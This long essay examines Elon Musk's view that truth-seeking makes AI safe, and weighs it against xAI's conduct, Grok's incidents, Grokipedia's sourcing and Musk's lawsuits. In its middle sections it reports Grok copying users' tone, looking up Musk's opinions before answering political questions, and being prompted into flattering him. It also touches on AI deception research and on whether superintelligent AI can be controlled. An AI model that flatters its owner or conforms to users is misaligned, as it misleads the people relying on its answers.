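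Patel illustrated the point with scientists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. They discovered new physics, so they must have sought the truth in their own field, yet nobody would have wanted them to grow ever more powerful. Musk replied that people stuck in such a system don't necessarily believe in it. He may be right about some of them, but he thereby concedes that a truth-seeker can do excellent science that serves terrible aims.

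Some philosophers believe that moral truths exist and that anyone who fully grasped them would act on them. If they are right, a perfect truth-seeker would also become good, but Musk doesn't argue for this view. He told Patel that he would tell Grok directly to remember to expand human consciousness. That seems sensible, but it is a moral instruction, and he had founded xAI on the idea of avoiding moral instructions.

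Alexander would instead build an AI that follows orders and then, if its owner still wanted to, order it to be curious. If it began dissecting people, the owner could tell it to stop. Musk doesn't think this will be possible. He told Patel that it would be foolish to assume humans could control something with a million times more intelligence than all of them. This is where Musk and most safety researchers really disagree. If control is impossible in the long run, only an AI's values can protect people, so it makes sense to look for the best goal. But the developer then gets no second chance, so it matters even more whether anyone can reliably give an AI the goal they chose, a problem Musk's theory barely addresses.

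### What is sound in the view

Honesty is still valuable because an operator can supervise an honest agent partly by asking what it has done. If the agent is dishonest, somebody has to check everything it does, which becomes impossible as it works faster and does more. Alignment researchers, who try to give AI systems the aims their developers intend, therefore spend much of their effort on deception, and MASK is one result.

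Musk also has the sensible idea that developers need "very good ways to look inside the mind of the AI", as he told Patel, so that an engineer could trace a false or deceptive answer to the stage of training that caused it. He said xAI was working on this and praised Anthropic for having done it well. When Patel asked what he was waiting for before expanding the programme a hundredfold, Musk said xAI had several hundred people and then explained why he preferred to call them engineers rather than researchers. He didn't say how many of them worked on the programme.

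Musk's complaint about other people's values also has some merit. Alexander, despite his objections, finds it creepy to program one culture's morality into an AI and worries that doing so could permanently stop moral progress.

### When safety work looks like censorship

The theory explains much of what xAI has done. If teaching a model to hold back teaches it to lie, then refusals are dangerous, and a safety department that adds more of them does harm. This matches the former employee's claim that Musk saw safety as a form of censorship. QOSHE reports that during the scandal over sexualised images in January 2026, Musk wrote that Grok's critics "just want to suppress free speech". The theory also fits his unhappiness about restrictions on the image generator, although editing a picture to put a real woman in a bikini is hard to describe as seeking truth.

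The view that AI goes wrong by lying could also explain why xAI relied on a test of lying to guard against loss of control, a choice that AI Lab Watch criticised.

Musk's idea of a good outcome may also affect his view of AI safety. When Patel described AI as the main risk on Musk's mind, Musk said he wasn't sure that it was, and that the important thing was the survival of consciousness, most of which would probably be artificial. He added that he was "very pro-human" and wanted people to be "along for the ride". Someone who counts the spread of intelligent machines as a large part of success has somewhat less to fear from losing control of them.

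A belief that truthfulness makes AI safe doesn't explain other parts of xAI's record. A company that thought dishonesty could make an AI murderous would hardly have set such a loose limit on lying and then dropped it. xAI's filters on biological weapons also show that it considers some true statements too dangerous to give out. Nor does the belief explain the late model cards or unnamed testers. Publishing test results is telling the truth about a product, so a devotion to truth should have made xAI quicker to do it than its rivals.

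### Has xAI built a truth-seeker?

Some of Grok's instructions do match Musk's stated aim. In 2025 its system prompt told it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims provided they were "well substantiated". Yudkowsky and Soares blame this line for the "MechaHitler" posts. xAI said that other instructions had made Grok copy users' tone. That explanation also counts against Musk's theory, because an AI that copies users' tone is conforming to them.

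Musk said at the time that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated", and that changing the system prompt hadn't solved the problem because it lay in the underlying model. His remedy was to remove the material he thought had contaminated the training data and train new versions on the rest. Removing errors from training data would help any model, but somebody has to decide what counts as an error, and on political questions a model will learn that person's mistakes along with their corrections.

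The same month, Grok 4 turned out to be searching for Musk's opinions before it answered political questions, including some about Israel and the Palestinians. Fortune (2025) reports that Samuel Marks of Anthropic cited this as an example of behaviour that xAI had not documented. xAI said that it had investigated and dealt with problems in the new model. It explained that, when asked for its opinion, Grok reasoned that an AI has none and looked up what its maker had said. This was probably an accident of training, since xAI then told Grok to stop, but it is strange behaviour for a system that its owner advertised as independent-minded.

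In November 2025, users found that Grok would rank Musk above everyone else at any task they named, according to 404 Media, which thought somebody had adjusted the model. Musk said people had manipulated Grok with adversarial prompts. Even if he was right, his explanation means that users could easily manipulate Grok into flattering its owner.

Other episodes count in Grok's favour. *Is Elon Musk a good person?* (Morris, 2025) reports that in January 2025 Grok told users Musk was not a good person, citing the spread of misinformation and labour practices at his companies. When Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, asked it about Musk's regard for truth, its answer mentioned his "casual disregard for vetting". Few companies' products criticise their owners so harshly. But whether somebody is a good person isn't a factual question, and Grok's condemnation of Musk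 in January and its extravagant praise of him in November can't both have been based on the evidence.

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) summarises earlier studies that disagree about Grok's political slant. Some place Grok with the left-leaning majority of language models. Another found it to be the only right-leaning model among eight, and a comparison of nine models found it the most ideologically expressive. The researchers may have tested different versions of Grok or asked different questions, so calling it either left-wing or right-wing is too simple.

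### Grokipedia

xAI's most ambitious attempt at truth-seeking is Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes. Musk launched it in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he had called "Wokepedia", and promised "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth".

*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared 883,858 Grokipedia articles, 99.8% of the encyclopedia at its launch, with Wikipedia's. About 56% carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia. On a scale of similarity in meaning to Wikipedia, where 1 is identical, those articles averaged 0.90 and the rest averaged 0.77. Some passages were word-for-word copies. An article about an Indian power station repeated a typing error from Wikipedia but did not credit Wikipedia.

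Grokipedia cited about twice as many sources, but on average they were worse.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to sources that Wikipedia's editors rate "generally reliable" | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to sources they rate "generally unreliable" | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one source they have blacklisted | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations to sites that score 0.6 or more out of 1 on an outside reliability scale | 27.4% | 21.3% |

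Wikipedia's editors made the ratings behind most of these figures, which favors Wikipedia, and Triedman does part-time contract work for an arm of the foundation that runs it. But the outside scale, which combines ratings by several groups of experts, shows a difference in the same direction. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, a tiny share of its citations, while Wikipedia cited neither.

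Grokipedia did better in some respects. Its 100 most-cited sites included 19 academic ones, compared with two for Wikipedia, and it relied more on government sources and less on news. Triedman and Mantzarlis also found that its entry on a Canadian actress was easier to read than Wikipedia's. They didn't check individual facts, and bad sources don't prove that an article is wrong.

Vlahos and colleagues looked for bias in a later version by comparing articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023 and had entries in both encyclopedias. Experts had already rated the politicians' parties on nine questions of ideology, such as immigration and the economic role of the state. The language models Grok, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral judged whether each article was neutral or biased for or against its subject.

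The judges rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, against 29.7% of Wikipedia's. Both encyclopedias tended to describe politicians favourably. Grokipedia's articles were especially favourable to the economic right and more critical of social liberals, whom Wikipedia's articles favoured. The percentages depend heavily on the judge, since Claude rated only 25% of all articles as neutral, while DeepSeek rated 86.9% as neutral. Vlahos and colleagues also used a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's rules, which might have biased the ratings. When they repeated the test without the definition on 100 pairs of articles, 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same.

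All four judges, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as more biased than Wikipedia. On a scale where 0 is neutral and 2 is strongly biased, the average difference was 0.239 in Claude's ratings and 0.041 in Grok's, the smallest of the four. Grok may therefore have rated its own work leniently. Still, a model built to defend xAI's products would probably not have rated Wikipedia as more neutral.

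## Do the warnings serve Musk's commercial interests?

A belief in truth-seeking doesn't explain why xAI published test results late or kept its testers anonymous. Some critics offer a simpler explanation, that Musk's warnings help his business and he doesn't let them constrain it.

A warning can be good for business and still be sincere. The owner of a smoke alarm company profits when people worry about fire, and may worry about it too. So the claim has to be that Musk issues his warnings, or chooses their timing and targets, partly because of what he stands to gain.

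### Bluff, weapon or exemption

| Version | What Musk believes | What he does with the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff | AI isn't especially dangerous | Uses them to win attention, influence or customers |
| Weapon | AI is dangerous | Presses them when they would hurt a rival |
| Exemption | AI is dangerous, mainly in other people's hands | Asks for restraint that he doesn't accept himself |

Hardly any prominent critic argues that Musk's warnings are insincere. Reid Hoffman came close in 2023 when he called the pause letter virtue signalling, but he was referring only to that letter. OpenAI's lawyers had a motive to make the accusation when Musk took the company to court. Axios reported that one of them, William Savitt, chose not to attack Musk's concerns about the danger and instead argued that Musk was at least as interested in profiting from advanced AI as OpenAI's team was.

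The view that Musk uses his warnings as a commercial weapon has more supporters. After the verdict, Savitt called the suit a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). In a 2024 post that Binance reproduced, Ari Paul, the founder of the investment firm BlockTower Capital, accused Musk of supporting regulation to get a "regulatory moat" against competitors.

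OpenAI also argued that Musk had been happy with a for-profit OpenAI as long as he expected to control it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers touched on the same worry about Musk's control while telling both sides to leave the dangers of AI out of the trial. She remarked that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands" (Fortune, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*, 2026).

OpenAI was not a neutral judge of Musk's motives. But its two accusations are compatible, because someone who trusts only himself with a technology will also want to slow everyone else down.

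### Why talk is weak evidence

A costly signal is an act that shows sincerity because an insincere person would lose too much by doing it. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

Suppose you think Musk is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. Suppose also that a sincere person in his position would warn the public with probability 0.9, and an insincere one with probability 0.7. A warning then multiplies the odds that he is sincere by 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.3, which raises your estimate from 50% to 56%.

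Now suppose he does something expensive, which a sincere person would do with probability 0.3 and an insincere one with probability 0.03. The odds that he is sincere rise tenfold, and your estimate goes from 50% to 91%. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, so it doesn't matter that most sincere people wouldn't have done it either.

Repeating the warning adds very little evidence of sincerity, since someone who was bluffing would repeat it too. Failing to make the gesture that requires a real sacrifice is only weak evidence of bluffing. With these numbers, it multiplies the odds of sincerity by 0.7 ÷ 0.97, or 0.72, which lowers your estimate from 50% to 42%.

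Dan Hendrycks is xAI's safety adviser, and his Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill. Opponents of the bill said his shares in an AI company gave him a conflict of interest. He gave away about $20 million worth of equity, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*. A lobbyist motivated by money would be very unlikely to do that.

This test can distinguish someone who believes his warnings from someone who is bluffing, but it can't identify a believer who uses his fears against competitors or exempts himself from them. To detect that, it helps to ask whom his proposals would burden. If Musk supports a measure that would burden xAI as much as its rivals, that counts against both possibilities.

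| Date | Act | Cost to Musk or xAI | Who stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Musk funds safety research | $10 million | Researchers |
| From 2015 | Musk funds OpenAI | About $38 million | A nonprofit that he helped to run |
| 2024 to 2026 | Musk sues OpenAI | Legal fees and awkward testimony | OpenAI's nonprofit arm, but also xAI |
| August 2024 | Musk supports SB 1047 | New duties and liability, if it had become law | The public, and perhaps established developers |
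| July 2025 | xAI agrees to sign one chapter of the EU code | Small, since the underlying law applied anyway | The public, and xAI through legal certainty |
| December 2025 | xAI sues over California's training-data law | Legal fees | xAI and other secretive developers |
| April 2026 | xAI sues over Colorado's AI law | Legal fees | Developers and users of decision-making software |

### The money he gave

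Musk's $10 million donation in 2015 is the hardest to explain by commercial interest, because he had no AI laboratory and received no stake in return. He could easily afford it, but he had signed an open letter on the same subject days earlier. If he had been bluffing to get publicity, the letter would already have given him that without a donation.

His support for OpenAI cost more, though less than he has claimed. When OpenAI launched in 2015, it said that Musk had committed to eventually donating as much as $1 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. In March 2023 he wrote that he had given the first $100 million. He later lowered the figure to about $50 million on CNBC. TechCrunch could definitely trace only about $15 million to him, according to the Tribune's *Musk never donated 100 mn to ChatGPT developer OpenAI*,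 though the source of much of OpenAI's early money was unclear.

The best figure for Musk's donations to OpenAI is probably the $38 million cited at the trial. This is consistent with OpenAI's (2024) public reply to his suit, which said the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from him. Musk therefore made a large gift, but later claimed to have given more than twice as much. Someone insincere could also exaggerate a gift, so only the actual amount is evidence of his sincerity.

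By OpenAI's account, Musk's demands changed in the autumn of 2017, when he insisted on majority ownership of a planned for-profit company, absolute control and the post of chief executive. OpenAI's other leaders refused. In January 2018 he told them that OpenAI would certainly fail unless it merged into Tesla, and he left the following month. OpenAI compiled this timeline to use against him, so it presumably left out whatever made him look better. Musk says he lost confidence in the other leaders.

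OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* includes notes of a September 2017 call. In them, Musk discusses how to turn the nonprofit into some kind of company that would still be essentially philanthropic, and adds that they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground". The notes are too brief to show whether he cared about looking good or wanted the new company to deserve its reputation.

The donations are good evidence against the bluff version, because a person who thought AI harmless would have had little reason to give a nonprofit laboratory $38 million. They are weaker evidence against the exemption version, because Musk stopped giving after he failed to get control of the laboratory.

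### The bill that would have bound xAI

Musk's support for SB 1047 is the best evidence that he would accept limits on his own company. On 26 August 2024, in the last week of the legislative session, he wrote on X that it was a "tough call" that would upset some people, but that California should probably pass the bill. *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that the bill would have required developers to write safety protocols, be able to shut down a runaway model, report security incidents and protect whistleblowers. Developers could also have been liable if their software ran out of control.

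Hetzner thought the law would probably affect Musk, who had just opened xAI's computing cluster in Memphis. Its whistleblower protections look especially relevant because Devin Kim says xAI fired him a year later for raising safety concerns.

Paul suspected that Musk had waited until the data centre was finished and now wanted rules to keep others out. Regulation can keep out smaller competitors, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and testing over more customers. But xAI was then a year-old company chasing OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all of which could have absorbed the costs more easily. The bill might have protected xAI from smaller companies, but they were not its main problem, and the bill would not have slowed the leaders without also burdening xAI.

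The industry was divided over the bill, so Musk was not just following a consensus. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, the investor Marc Andreessen, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed it, while Geoffrey Hinton supported it.

The governor vetoed SB 1047 a month later (Fortune, 2024), so xAI never had to comply. Musk's support still has some value, because he couldn't have known in August that the bill would be vetoed. But that support consisted of a post on X, a small commitment compared with Hendrycks's $20 million.

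### What xAI does about laws that exist

xAI has been more selective about rules that actually apply to it. In July 2025 it announced that it would sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice. The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) quotes its complaint that other parts of the code and the law behind it were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and that the copyright provisions went too far.

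The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the code without such a reservation, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI has to show by other means that it complies with the law on transparency and copyright. Meta isn't on the list, so a large AI company could refuse the whole code.

Signing added little to xAI's obligations, because the law imposes the same duties on companies whether or not they sign. The code is a way to demonstrate compliance with those duties, and signing reduces the paperwork. Someone who mainly feared a catastrophe would choose exactly this chapter, but so would someone who wanted to avoid the copyright chapter, which could be expensive for a company that trains its models on enormous amounts of other people's writing.

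xAI's lawsuits are harder to reconcile with Musk's warnings. On 29 December 2025 it sued to block California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a general summary of the data they use to train AI systems. The summary has to cover things such as the sources, the amount of data and whether it includes copyrighted or personal information. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by a policy group that supports the law, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both published disclosures under it.

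xAI makes three arguments:

1. The law forces the company to speak, which violates its right to free speech under the First Amendment.
2. The law destroys the value of its trade secrets, which amounts to taking its property.
3. The law is too vague for a company to know what it requires.

In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win on any of these points (Insurance Journal, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). xAI appealed, and on 18 November the appeal judges also seemed to doubt its challenge (Atkins, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, 2026).

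Training data is somewhat relevant to catastrophic risk. CAIDP argues that removing dangerous material from the data is probably the best protection against a model that helps people build weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has removed it if the data is secret. A general summary of the data might not show this either.

The free-speech argument matters more than the arguments about property and vagueness because it could do much more damage to safety laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that the outcome depends on how strictly the judges apply the First Amendment. xAI wants "strict scrutiny", under which few disclosure laws would survive. The lower court used a less demanding test, and California argues for an even more lenient one. A broad victory for xAI could endanger the reporting duties in SB 53 and in similar laws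 in New York and Illinois.

A company that only wanted to protect its data could therefore have left out the free-speech claim. Lawyers usually make every argument they have, so including the claim doesn't prove that xAI hopes to overturn the safety laws, but it does suggest that protecting them wasn't a priority. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a group that filed a brief against xAI, told Transformer that one could plausibly read the company as opposing all government disclosure requirements for AI. He and Tyler Whitmer also made the case to the public in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (2026), which compares the summary to a list of ingredients on food.

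xAI opened a second front in April 2026, when it sued over Colorado's AI Act. That law tries to prevent discrimination by software that helps to decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. xAI again relied on free speech, and added that Colorado was regulating companies in other states and denying equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The federal government joined the case on xAI's side. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* calls this the Trump administration's first move in court to limit the states' power over AI.

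Musk could defend both suits by saying that he wants strict rules against catastrophes and few rules about anything else. That position is coherent, and xAI isn't known to have sued over SB 53. But when he backed SB 1047, he wrote that for more than 20 years he had advocated regulating AI just as governments regulate any technology that poses a potential risk to the public. Bias in hiring is a risk to the public, though not a catastrophic one, so xAI's record since 2024 fits a narrower principle than the one he stated.

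### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's warnings and his commercial interests overlap most in his suit against OpenAI. He filed it in 2024, and it went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. He accused his fellow co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit into a business and getting rich from it, and accused Microsoft of helping them.

Musk's complaint against OpenAI was partly about safety. His lawyer Steven Molo argued that OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to safety after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023. Axios reported that Musk testified that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it.

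If the pursuit of profit makes a laboratory unsafe, it should do so whoever owns the laboratory. By that standard xAI is part of the danger, since Musk acknowledged on the stand that it is a for-profit company. He didn't have to explain why xAI was different, because SpaceX was preparing to list its shares and securities rules restricted what he could say. This exchange is the clearest evidence for the view that Musk exempts his own company from his warnings.

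Savitt then asked what Musk knew about OpenAI's safety procedures. Musk answered that a company seeking profit couldn't be safe. When asked about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for a system card, he smiled and said, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" xAI had published a card for Grok 4.20 about three weeks earlier. Axios interpreted the answer as trolling, so it may show impatience with Savitt more than ignorance of system cards.

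Savitt also suggested that Grok had learned from racist and sexist material. Musk replied that reading something racist doesn't make a person racist. That may be true of people, but Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" in posts the previous summer. By the time Axios published its account, neither side had brought up those posts or the sexualised images of real people.

OpenAI's lawyer also asked Musk whether xAI, which makes Grok, had ever "distilled" OpenAI's technology, meaning trained a model on the output of OpenAI's models. Musk said that AI companies generally do this to each other and that xAI had "partly" done so, according to New York Times and Reuters reports relayed by TechRound. He later told the court that using other AIs to validate one's own was standard practice.

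Training on a competitor's models may well be standard practice. But Musk had accused OpenAI in 2023 of training its AI to lie, and he holds that such training could make an AI murderous. Someone who firmly believed this would be wary of using OpenAI's models to train Grok, which might learn to lie too. xAI could have checked the material first, or used it only for subjects such as mathematics, where lying isn't much of a worry. The testimony reported by TechRound doesn't show whether xAI did either.

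OpenAI replied that Musk had supported a for-profit arm himself, that his donations came with no conditions, and that he was unhappy because the company had done so well without him. It said he was suing to hurt a competitor. It also raised an "unclean hands" defence, arguing that Musk did not deserve the court's help because he had tried to hire away OpenAI's staff to build a rival.

The remedies Musk asked for are better evidence about his motives than either side's speeches. In an earlier filing, according to DW, he claimed that he was personally entitled to between $65.5 billion and $109.43 billion of OpenAI's value. By the trial, he was asking for up to $150 billion to go to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation instead. Giving up his own claim is only weak evidence of sincerity, because the claim was slim and he would have lost nothing he owned. He also asked the court to remove Altman and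 Brockman and to dismantle the for-profit company, which might have made OpenAI more careful but would certainly have crippled xAI's most prominent competitor.

On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case. Goldman (2026) explains in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that he had three years to sue. According to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), the jury found that he had known of OpenAI's plans as early as 2021. His lawyers said they would appeal.

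The verdict doesn't settle whether Musk was sincere. The jurors never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that they didn't reach the unclean-hands defence either. The judge had also told the parties that the case was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", so the court heard little evidence that would test his fears.

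If Musk knew of the plans in 2021, he waited about three years to sue, and he founded xAI in the meantime. This delay would be expected if he used the lawsuit as a weapon to help his own competing laboratory, since he didn't have one in 2021. But OpenAI also released ChatGPT and took another $10 billion from Microsoft in those years, so someone who cared only about its mission might have lost patience at about the same time.

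xAI also sued OpenAI over trade secrets, in a dispute about confidential information from former xAI employees. A judge dismissed that suit in June 2026, as reported in Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. Musk's side was evidently willing to fight OpenAI in court over purely commercial matters too. On the other hand, SpaceX rents data centres to Anthropic, which makes little sense if his aim is to slow every rival down.

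### Nine years without a laboratory to protect

Musk began warning about AI in 2014, nine years before he founded xAI. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that he invented the danger to help his company.

The same warnings were also better evidence of sincerity when Musk had no AI company. The invented probability of 0.7 that an insincere speaker would give a warning was for someone with something to gain. Without an AI company, that probability might have been 0.2. A warning would then have multiplied the odds of sincerity by 4.5 instead of 1.3, raising a 50% estimate to 82%.

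Musk did have something to lose from AI regulation. When he asked state governors to regulate AI in 2017, Tesla was already selling driver-assistance software, which an agency with broad powers over AI might have scrutinized.

Private warnings would be even better evidence, because there is no public to impress, but most of the evidence for them is Musk's own word. He testified that he had talked to "anyone and everyone" about AI safety until his brother told him it was "a buzzkill", and that he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him. Savitt asked whether anyone except Musk had ever said that the meeting was about AI safety.

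He was not completely neutral throughout those nine years, either. He helped lead OpenAI until early 2018, so a warning about Google's AI could help OpenAI. However, OpenAI was a nonprofit, and he owned no part of it. After he left, he had no laboratory for another five years, and he kept issuing warnings during that time.

His early record is much less informative about the other two versions. Before xAI existed, he couldn't use the warnings to protect it or exempt it from them, so his conduct before 2023 doesn't show how he would behave once he had an AI company of his own. The closest evidence comes from 2017. Months after he urged the governors to regulate AI companies, he demanded absolute control of OpenAI, according to OpenAI's account.
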